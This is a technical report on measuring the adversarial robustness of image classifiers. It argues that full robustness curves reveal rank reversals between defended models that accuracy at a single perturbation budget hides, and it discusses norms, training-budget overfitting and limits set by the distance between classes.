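# Robustness curves versus adversarial accuracy at a single perturbation budget

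## Minimal distances, budgets and the robustness curve

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it return a wrong label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness curve is a graph of the classifier's accuracy against the size of the largest alteration the attacker is allowed to make. It is more common to report only the accuracy at a single size. Both the curve and the single accuracy depend on how far each picture lies from the nearest version of it that the classifier gets wrong.

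### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Computers usually store a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the red, green and blue in each pixel. Researchers mostly divide these numbers by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Much of this field runs its tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it consists of 3,072 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A small change to the image is then a short move away from that point.

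Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with a great many adjustable constants called parameters. A network computes one score per class from the numbers in the image, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training means running the network on images with known labels and making small changes to the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The trained network's clean accuracy is the share of images in a separate test set that it labels correctly.

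The scores divide the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label, and the border between regions is called the decision boundary. An adversarial example is an image on the wrong side of that border, very close to an ordinary image on the right side. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show a photograph that a network labels "whale" next to a nearly identical one that it labels "turtle". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, got wrong labels from Inception v3, a network for large photographs, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a colour value by one step out of 255.

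The new label counts as wrong because the change to the picture is small, and everyone assumes that the right answer has stayed the same. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) states this assumption explicitly. It becomes less reliable as the changes grow. Evaluations of this kind also tend to assume a strong attacker who knows the network's structure and all its parameters. Here, the attacker succeeds if the network gives any wrong label.

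Networks with standard training still have no defence against adversarial examples, more than a decade after researchers first described them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one such network labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

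### Four ways to measure a change

"Slightly" needs a measure. Write δ for the list of changes, so that δᵢ is the amount by which the attacker moves the i-th number of the image. Nearly all of the literature measures the size of δ with a norm from one family:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Different values of p give very different notions of a small change, and four of them matter in practice.

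The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ and ignores by how much. Picture specks of dust on a photograph: there may be only a few, but each can be any colour. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double its count, and the formula breaks down at p = 0. The name has stuck.)

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget can concentrate the changes in one spot or spread them over the whole picture, as long as the total stays within the budget.

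The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, as given by Pythagoras' theorem. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change the image in any of its 3,072 dimensions, or any combination of them, as long as the result stays within a fixed distance of the original.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any one number in the input. If the input has 3,072 numbers, an attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget may change all of them at once, but none by more than that budget.

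Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image illustrate how much these measures differ. The first shifts every colour value by 8/255, which adds faint noise across the whole image. The second changes only one pixel, from black to white.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of altered pixels | 1,024 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of all changes | 96.4 | 3 |
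| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

The haze and the white dot are almost the same size under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ the dot is about 32 times as large as the haze, and under ℓ1 the ratio is reversed. A distance can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is stated. The counts in the ℓ0 row also depend on a convention. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, whereas counting colour values separately would give 3,072 for the haze and 3 for the dot.

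Different units also make distances harder to compare between papers. Carlini and Wagner report distances on a scale from 0 to 1, while Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, set a threshold of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.078 on the first scale. Writing a distance as a fraction such as 8/255 avoids the confusion because it gives both the number of steps and the length of the scale.

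### The budget and the usual score

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. With a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞, the attacker may change each colour value independently by up to eight steps out of 255. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of all test images that stay correctly classified under every change within the budget.

Nobody can test every image in a box with 3,072 dimensions, so evaluators run attack programs that search for a change that causes a misclassification, and they count an image as robust if the search fails. A better search might have succeeded, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

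Budgets are also used in training more robust networks. Adversarial training, the most studied defence according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*, replaces the training images with versions that an attack has altered within some budget, then trains the network on them as usual. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min–max problem, which is to find the parameters that minimise the average loss when an attacker alters each image, within the budget, to maximise its loss.

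RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks with such defences, ranks its entries at one fixed reference budget per track. The CIFAR-10 tracks use 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞. Bunzel reports that the most robust model in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

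The network fails on 24.7% of the test images at the reference budget of 8/255. It gets 6.4% wrong with no attacker present, so the other 18.3% are lost somewhere between a budget of zero and 8/255. The two published numbers don't show whether the network loses these images at 1/255, only at 7/255, or somewhere in between.

### The distance to the nearest error

To answer that, one has to drop the fixed budget and ask, for each image, how large a change it takes to cause an error. The minimal adversarial distance d(x) of an image x with correct label y is the size of the smallest such change. In the form that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use, with f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x:

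d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ is still a valid image

A valid image has pixel values between 0 and 1. If the classifier already misclassifies x, no change is needed, so d(x) = 0.

We can work out the distance by hand for a very simple classifier. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier labels it "cat" whenever the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 is above zero. A cat picture with the numbers 0.6 and 0.5 has a score of 1.8 + 2.0 − 3 = 0.8, which the attacker has to bring down to zero.

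Under ℓ∞ the attacker does best to lower both numbers by the same amount. Each unit then lowers the score by 7, so the distance is 0.8/7, or about 0.114. Under ℓ1 the attacker does best to change only x₂, which has the larger weight, and the distance is 0.8/4 = 0.2. Under ℓ2 the shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary, and the distance is 0.8/√(3² + 4²) = 0.8/5 = 0.16. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the general formulas for a boundary that is a straight line or a flat plane. The distance is always the score divided by a combination of the weights, and only the way the weights are combined depends on the norm.

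A neural network's decision boundary bends, and no such formula exists for it. Evaluators have to search for the smallest harmful change, and the one they find may be larger than the true minimum. The definitions below assume that the true d(x) is known.

### From distances to a curve

Fix a budget ε and look at one image. If d(x) is at most ε, the smallest change that causes an error fits inside the budget, and the attacker can use it. If d(x) is greater than ε, no harmful change fits, and the image stays correctly classified whatever the attacker tries. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test images whose distance is greater than ε:

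ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) / (number of test images)

The robustness curve plots ρ(ε) as ε increases from zero. At ε = 0 it equals the clean accuracy, because the only images excluded from the count are those the classifier already gets wrong. As ε grows, the curve can stay level or fall but never rise, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Drawing the curve from a list of distances takes almost no computation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines from 2019, describes sorting the adversarial examples by distance and sweeping a threshold along them.

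Statisticians will recognise the result. The cumulative distribution of the distances, F(ε), is the share of images with d(x) at most ε. Every image has a distance either at most ε or above it, so

ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε)

Bastani and colleagues had defined nearly the same F in 2016 and called it "adversarial frequency". They measured the distance to a change in the label the network predicts, whether or not that label was correct, so their version differs from F on images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

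The identity also lets us recover the distribution of distances from the curve, so the two hold the same information. Each image lowers the curve by its share of the total at its own distance. If the curve for a hundred images drops by three percentage points at ε = 5/255, three of those images have a distance of 5/255. Only the original list shows which image has which distance.

Robust accuracy at a single budget is one point on this curve. It shows how many images have minimal distances above the budget, but not how far above. It also doesn't distinguish between remaining images that fail only under a perturbation as large as the budget and those that are misclassified without any perturbation.

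The curves in this report show accuracy, ρ(ε), which falls as the budget grows. Göpfert and colleagues, who defined the robustness curve, and later Risse and colleagues plot the error, 1 − ρ(ε), so their curves rise instead.

### Two models and ten images

An invented example with ten test images is small enough to check by counting. The distances are in ℓ∞, in units of 1/255, and in ascending order for each model:

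- Model A: 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10
- Model B: 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 8, 8, 9, 9

Real distances need not be whole numbers, but whole numbers make the steps easy to follow. Counting the distances above each budget gives both curves.

| Budget ε (in units of 1/255) | Robust accuracy of model A | Robust accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
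| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 30% | 40% |
| 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

In the row for ε = 4, model A misclassifies the four images at distances 0, 2, 3 and 4 and classifies the other six correctly. The image at distance 4 is included because the attacker may use the full budget. Model B misclassifies its four images at distance 0 and also classifies six correctly. Both models therefore have an adversarial accuracy of 60% at this budget, although model A labels nine of the ten unmodified images correctly and model B only six.

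## Deciding whether one budget is enough

Model A leads at 3/255, the two models tie at 4/255, model B leads at 7/255, and model A leads again at 9/255. Someone with a reason to favour either model could report accurate results at a budget where that model wins.

The lead changes because the two models' distances are clustered differently. Model B has no image with a distance between 5 and 8, so its curve stays level at 40% there while model A loses one more image at each step. A crossing is a budget at which two curves meet and their order reverses. Models A and B have two crossings, one at 7/255, where B moves ahead, and one at 9/255, where A moves ahead again. The tie at 4/255 is not a crossing, because A leads on both sides of it.

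### Any sequence of winners is possible

Risse and colleagues proved that such reversals can follow any pattern. For any two finite lists of positive budgets with no budget in common, there exist a data set and two classifiers such that the first classifier has higher robust accuracy at every budget on the first list, and the second has higher robust accuracy at every budget on the second list.

Their construction uses "images" that each consist of a single number. In a small version of it, classifier L answers "dog" for any number from −4 upwards and "cat" below that, while classifier R answers "dog" only from 4 upwards. All the cats lie below −4 and all the dogs above 4, so both classifiers label every unmodified image correctly.

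The attacker now has a budget of at most 4. To fool L, the attacker can push a cat up past −4, but cannot use the dogs, which are all more than 8 away from L's boundary. For R, only the dogs are in reach. The positions of the cats therefore determine L's curve and the positions of the dogs determine R's, so we can shape each curve separately. We place one dog at 4.5, two cats at −5.5, two dogs at 6.5 and two cats at −7.5.

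| Budget | Errors of L (out of 7) | Errors of R (out of 7) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | L |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | R |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | L |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | R |

With more images, and the two boundaries further apart, the lead can change hands as often as one likes.

A reversal in one norm need not appear in another. For a classifier with a straight boundary, changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve along the budget axis, by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are equal for weights of 1 and 0, but for weights of 1 and 1 the ℓ∞ distances are smaller by a factor of √2. Because this factor can differ between two classifiers, changing the norm can add or remove a crossing between their curves. Risse and colleagues draw a pair of classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

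All of this shows that reversals can happen. How often they happen between networks that people actually train is an empirical matter.

### Early evidence from trained networks

Risse and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 networks that share one small design but were trained differently. Each has two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and two ordinary layers. AT is adversarial training. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, trains on a provable bound for the loss under attack. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a term that rewards a wide margin between the training images and the decision boundary, and MMR-UNIV rewards such margins under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once. The table gives each network's robust error under ℓ∞, which is the share of test images it gets wrong under attack.

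| Budget | AT | KW | MMR + AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 4/255 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training (AT) ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, while KW rises from third to first. All three budgets are ordinary, since papers typically test CIFAR-10 at up to 10/255. The reversal between AT and KW is also large. On the full test set of 10,000 images, AT leads KW by five points at 1/255 and trails it by nineteen at 8/255. AT's last place means little, however, because it is last by only one point.

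The table is weak evidence about current models. Its networks are tiny, and the best of them classifies only 27% of images correctly at 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the RobustBench leader.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, found that two better-known defences, both trained for 8/255, changed rank as the budget grew. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was TRADES, a variant that penalises the network when its outputs on an image and on the altered copy differ. TRADES had the higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but the lower at 0.15 (about 38/255). A sceptic could reasonably dismiss this reversal because the second budget is nearly five times 8/255.

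Their figures contain another crossing, which is harder to dismiss because it falls within the range both networks were trained to handle. On unmodified images, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and TRADES scored 84.9%. At 8/255, against an attack that takes repeated small steps, the adversarially trained network scored 48.3% and TRADES scored 56.8%. The curves must therefore cross somewhere between zero and 8/255.

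Readers can run the same check on any leaderboard. If the model with the higher clean accuracy has the lower robust accuracy, the two curves cross below the reference budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists the top three CIFAR-10 entries from its own leaderboard, and their clean accuracy (92.23%, 91.10% and 88.50%) and robust accuracy (66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64%) fall in the same order. These curves need not cross, but they could still cross beyond the 8/255 budget, or twice before it.

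### Thirty defended models in 2026

In the broadest recent test, Scionis and colleagues evaluated 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. They ranked the models at ten budgets with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Across the ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two under ℓ∞.

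Those counts are less alarming than they sound, because a very small change in accuracy can change a model's rank. At the ℓ2 reference budget of 0.5, AutoAttack puts five of the CIFAR-10 models between 64.2% and 65.8%. With 1,000 test images, random variation in which images are chosen can shift the gap between two such models by a point or two. Ranks also mean little where accuracies approach zero. Three of the CIFAR-10 models already score 0.0% at 8/255 under ℓ∞, so their order there is arbitrary.

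The ℓ2 count has another problem. Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ2 perturbations, including one that was also trained against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. At least twelve of the 17 models that moved were therefore evaluated in a norm they had not been trained for.

The individual crossings are better evidence than the rank counts. Scionis and colleagues plot two pairs whose order reverses beyond the reference budget:

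| Pair | Norm and reference budget | Robust accuracy at the reference budget |
|---|---|---|
| C19 and C9 | ℓ2, 0.5 | C19 70.3%, C9 58.9% |
| I3 and I1 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | I3 54.1%, I1 45.3% |

At the reference budget, C19 leads C9 by 11.4 points and I3 leads I1 by 8.8, gaps far too large to be luck. But C9 and I1 overtake them at larger budgets, and by enough to matter. C9 gains more after the crossing than it loses before it, so the area under its whole curve is slightly larger than the area under C19's. The areas for I3 and I1 are almost equal. The objection about norms applies to the comparison of C19 and C9, because C19 was trained only on ℓ∞ changes and C9 on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. It doesn't apply to I3 and I1, which both had ℓ∞ training.

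Scionis and colleagues observed a reversal beyond the reference budget for only one ℓ∞ pair, I1 and I3. Since most robust training targets ℓ∞, this gives some support for using a single budget, but the support is limited because the count leaves out crossings at smaller budgets.

Their own area scores also imply other ℓ∞ crossings. If one curve never dips below another, the area under it cannot be smaller. At 8/255, C20 beats C17 by 64.7% to 62.6%, and C4 beats C6 by 67.9% to 66.7%. On ImageNet, I3 beats I4 at 4/255 by 54.1% to 51.3%. In each pair, the model that wins at the reference budget has the smaller area, so the curves must cross. The practical harm is modest because all three gaps at that budget are under three points. A reader sees a near-tie slightly favouring one model, when the other does better over the range as a whole.

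### A reshuffle below the reference budget

Smaller budgets matter a great deal in the results of *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking each training image with one step instead of many. Teymourian and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with their own method, SORA, and with several rival methods, using a training budget of 8/255. They then attacked all the networks at five budgets with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever it leaves. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for six of the methods. PGD-10 and TRADES, which are slower because they use several attack steps per training image, are included for comparison.

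| Training method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 74.26 | 60.83 | 36.61 | 16.59 | 6.21 |
| GradAlign | 71.61 | 61.64 | 42.04 | 23.44 | 10.49 |
| ELLE | 71.35 | 61.90 | 39.69 | 20.09 | 7.96 |
| SORA | 68.97 | 62.72 | 43.97 | 28.45 | 14.17 |
| PGD-10 | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 | 16.96 |
| TRADES | 69.05 | 61.16 | 45.87 | 32.59 | 20.05 |

Teymourian and colleagues themselves point out that GradAlign and ELLE lead SORA at 3/255 but trail it from 5/255 onwards. ATAS drops from first place at 3/255 to last at 5/255. PGD-10 and TRADES are level at 9/255, but TRADES is two points ahead at 13/255.

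Among eleven of the twelve methods, the five with the highest robust accuracy at 3/255 have the lowest at 13/255. The comparison leaves out the simplest one-step method, whose network has almost no robust accuracy at any of these budgets.

Some of these gaps are small. SORA leads GradAlign by only 1.1 points at 5/255, and repeated training runs of SORA at 8/255 differ by about half a point. SORA's five-point lead at 13/255 and GradAlign's 2.6-point lead at 3/255 are too large for that variation to explain. PGD is also a weaker test than AutoAttack and may overstate the robustness of some networks more than others, but only a very uneven bias could produce a near-complete reversal.

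Most of the changes in ranking happen by 9/255, where the four weakest methods are the same four as at 13/255. A ranking at 8/255 would therefore be a fair guide to the order at larger budgets but a bad one to the order at 3/255. This fits the results of Scionis and colleagues, who found few ℓ∞ crossings beyond the reference budget. It also suggests looking for crossings between zero and the reference budget, at least for networks of this kind.

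A single budget can also mislead when no curves cross. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compares a new training method with two networks trained on PGD attacks. Up to a budget of 0.020, the three defended networks differ by one to fourteen test images. At large budgets the new method falls behind, as its underlying approximation would suggest. An evaluation at 0.020 alone would have shown a tie and hidden this gap.

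### Overfitting to the training budget

The reference budget may itself cause some of these patterns. A score at 8/255 does not measure how far beyond the budget an image's nearest error lies, so a training method that moves the decision boundary just past 8/255 for as many images as possible will score well, regardless of accuracy at larger budgets.

Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for networks trained with MMR + AT on several data sets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). The training budget for both was 0.1 under ℓ∞, and both curves change slope at about 0.1. A curve steepens just past 0.1 if many images withstand perturbations of that size but not slightly larger ones. They rightly call this only a possible sign of overfitting. To show that the training caused it, one would have to train the same network at several budgets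 and check whether the change in slope moves with the budget.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) adds a second case from Fashion-MNIST. A network trained at 0.1 keeps a robust accuracy of 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2. It cannot have lost more than 27 points between zero and 0.1, since no network starts above 100%, but it lost almost 65 between 0.1 and 0.2. On average, then, the curve falls at least 2.4 times as steeply beyond the training budget as before it. Two budgets can't show where the steep part begins, and an ordinary S-shaped curve could produce the same figures. What they do show is that a good score at the training budget is no guide to the score at twice that budget. (A network with standard training scored zero at both.)

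Teymourian and colleagues describe a stranger failure, epsilon overfitting, in networks trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves every colour value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. When FGSM is also used for testing, one such network has 38.17% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 and 91.33% at 5/255.

True robust accuracy can never rise with the budget, so where measured accuracy rises, FGSM must be missing errors. PGD finds them, and the network's accuracy against it is 0.04% at 5/255. The network has learned to withstand steps of certain lengths in the FGSM direction but remains vulnerable to almost any other attack.

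An evaluator who ran FGSM only at 5/255 would have reported 91% and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Testing a second budget would reveal it immediately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends routinely checking that the attack succeeds more often as the budget grows and that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at very large budgets. This check is worth running even for someone who plans to publish only one number.

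### The case for a fixed budget

One good reason researchers established fixed-budget testing is that it makes claims precise enough to test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask for specific claims, such as 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full access to the network. Anyone can try to refute that claim by finding enough harmful changes within the budget, whereas "our model is robust" is too vague to refute. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the conditions its own authors had set. They ask anyone who tests under different conditions to say so, since a failure there doesn't contradict the original claim.

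In a related complaint, Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, tested defences without considering what they were for. It also allowed changes too large to be meaningful and averaged its results over different norms. The averaged score does not correspond to any real attacker. Carlini explains that a score of 60% describes an attacker who picks a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%), then picks an attack at random, and fails 60% of the time.

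RobustBench was partly a response to such problems. Croce and colleagues match its tracks to the conditions the submitted models were trained for, and they take its budgets from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the correct label should stay the same. A curve that extends to large enough budgets is open to both of Carlini's objections. At 30/255, it measures a model trained for 8/255 against perturbations that its makers never claimed it would withstand, and the correct labels of the perturbed images may no longer be certain.

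A single budget also makes results easier to compare. AutoAttack has no settings for the user to choose, and its internal settings stay the same across data sets, models and norms. Using it with a fixed budget let RobustBench compare more than 120 evaluations on the same terms. If everyone has to report accuracy at 8/255, nobody can choose a budget that flatters their model, as was possible with models A and B.

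Saving computation used to be the most practical argument for a single budget. A fixed-budget attack can stop at the first error, and each of AutoAttack's four attacks runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Risse and colleagues list the computation needed to produce curves for large networks as a limitation of their own proposal. The gap has since narrowed. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 passes through the network per image under ℓ∞, depending on how robust the model was. Their attacks for whole curves come in versions of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. A single budget therefore takes far less computation for a weak model, but for a strong one the 4,000-pass curve takes less than a single AutoAttack score.

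At the ℓ∞ reference budgets, AutoAttack still found more errors than the 12,000-pass version on 8 of the 13 models. But the 12,000-pass version fell short by an average of only 0.2 points, which seems a small loss of accuracy in exchange for the rest of the curve.

### What a curve answers

Most of these arguments are for stated conditions and careful attacks, and a curve can have both. A claim about 8/255 is still one point on the curve and is just as easy to refute. A curve also makes comparison easier, because a paper that used 4/255 and one that used 8/255 can both be checked against it. Publishing the curve also prevents researchers from picking a favorable budget, as long as it covers the whole range.

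The objection about training is a good reason to limit how far the curve extends, but it doesn't apply below the training budget, since a claim that a network withstands changes of up to 8/255 also covers smaller changes. The reversals among the fast-trained networks at 3/255 and 5/255 are therefore well within the range those networks were trained for, and nobody can dismiss them as the result of an unfair test.

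When two robustness curves cross, neither model is more robust at every budget, so ranking them on a leaderboard requires someone to decide which budgets count. Using a fixed reference budget settles this by convention. This is quick and open to inspection, but the convention may not suit a particular buyer's intended use. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to choose based on where along the curve robustness matters most to them.

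The evaluator first has to choose a relevant range of budgets and then check whether the curves cross inside it. If one curve lies above the other over the whole range, any single budget in that range gives the right order, but not the size of the gap at other budgets. C6 and C9 are such a pair under ℓ∞, with C9's curve below C6's throughout, so their scores at 8/255 (36.0% and 66.7%) are enough to choose between them. If the curves cross inside the range, no single budget gives an order that holds across it, and the evaluator should report the curves and where they cross.

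## Choosing the norm and the range of budgets

Anyone who draws a robustness curve has to choose a norm and a largest budget. Both choices can change which model looks better, and the largest budget also affects any area computed under the curve. An evaluator should therefore be able to justify both.

### Running the axis to zero

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the budget axis until accuracy reaches zero, which tests the attack more than the model. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an attack that still fails at very large budgets must have a bug.

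Some robustness results are impossible for any classifier. Under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, because every colour value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of the middle. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, and CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the label is wrong for 90% of the test images. Robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed 10%. The guidelines give a similar check for MNIST under ℓ2. For the median digit, an image with a different label lies less than 9 away, so a median minimal distance above 9 is not credible.

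Extending the axis to budgets large enough to turn images grey helps catch mistakes, but most of that range is useless for comparing models because the images become unrecognisable long before then. Comparisons need a shorter range, with an upper limit based on either the measured distance between classes in the data or what people can still recognise.

### Half the distance between classes

Suppose a cat photograph and a dog photograph are a distance D apart. The picture halfway between them is D/2 from each, so an attacker with a budget of D/2 can reach it from either one. Whatever label the classifier gives this picture is wrong for the cat or for the dog. The classifier therefore can't be robust on both photographs at a budget of D/2 or more.

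Applying the argument to every point on the line between them shows that their minimal adversarial distances add up to at most D. A classifier can have a minimal adversarial distance of almost D for the cat, but its distance for the dog must then be close to zero.

Risse and colleagues measured each image's inter-class distance, which is the distance to the nearest image of a different class. They sampled 10,000 images from each data set below, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. The last two columns show half the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found.

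| Data set | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Half, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 9 |

They concluded that any CIFAR-10 classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from a budget of about 0.25, where the attacker can turn one image completely into another. This limit is about twice as high as it should be, because the attacker only has to reach an image halfway between the two. The trade-off therefore begins at about 0.135. They are still right that a budget of 0.3, which is common for MNIST, makes no sense for the traffic signs. Even 8/255 is only just below the limit for that dataset.

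Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, correctly set the robustness radius at half the minimum distance between classes. They call data r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and they prove that a classifier on such data can have perfect accuracy and robustness up to r. This classifier picks the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than r, the result is still less than r from a cat and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "cat".

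Yang and colleagues report that the separation of real data is three to seven times the usual budgets. They define separation as the full distance between classes, 2r, but *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies the same multiples to r, which overstates r by a factor of two. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, r is only about 1.5 times the usual budget of 8/255.

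The smallest distance also depends heavily on which images are in the sample, and a larger sample is more likely to contain a close pair. In the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, Yang and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.212, which lowers the limit from 34/255 to 27/255. In SVHN, one picture appears twice with different labels, so the smallest distance is zero until someone removes the duplicate. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses half the smallest distance as the budget for tests with random corruptions. This ties the budget to the data, but a single labelling error could reduce it to zero.

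If two of 10,000 test images are close enough to conflict, the classifier must get one of them wrong, which lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Perfect robustness is therefore impossible beyond half the smallest distance between classes, but accuracy may not have to fall noticeably until the budget is much larger.

Measuring how much accuracy any classifier must lose at a given budget requires counting all the conflicts, meaning pairs of images from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same picture. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) did this under ℓ2 in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. They linked the conflicting images, then calculated the lowest error any classifier could achieve given those links. On CIFAR-10, that error was 0 at budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, while the best provably robust models at the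 time had errors of 60% and 80%. The first conflict occurs at a budget of about 1.8, half the smallest ℓ2 distance that Risse and colleagues found (3.61), so the unavoidable loss seems to be negligible even slightly beyond that point.

Zero error is not a realistic target, because the ideal classifier in this calculation knows every image in advance, whereas a real network has to label new ones. But the calculation does rule out the classes being too close together as an explanation for poor robustness. Class distances are at best a rough guide to difficulty. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that they correlate with robust accuracy, but that robust accuracy could still differ between versions of MNIST with equal distances.

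### What people can still recognise

A perturbation can make a picture of a cat unrecognisable well before it is large enough to turn the picture into the nearest photograph of a dog. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) therefore sets the largest budget on the CIFAR-10 axis by eye. It offers two ℓ∞ limits: 16/255, beyond which people can see the change, and 30/255, beyond which they no longer recognise the class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) similarly treats 0.125, or about 32/255, as enough to change the true class.

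The reference budget of 8/255 looks safe by this standard, though papers tend to adopt it from earlier work without justifying it. Teymourian and colleagues use it because previous work did, but lower it to 3/255 for greyscale medical images so that the changes stay invisible and the labels stay correct. Risse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no stated reasons for the usual budgets.

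Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether images still fit their original labels after perturbations of size 8/255. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against AutoAttack. They showed the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images it got wrong to three people and GPT-4. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

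If people labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. A classifier that sees as people do may therefore be unable to get a perfect score at 8/255. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

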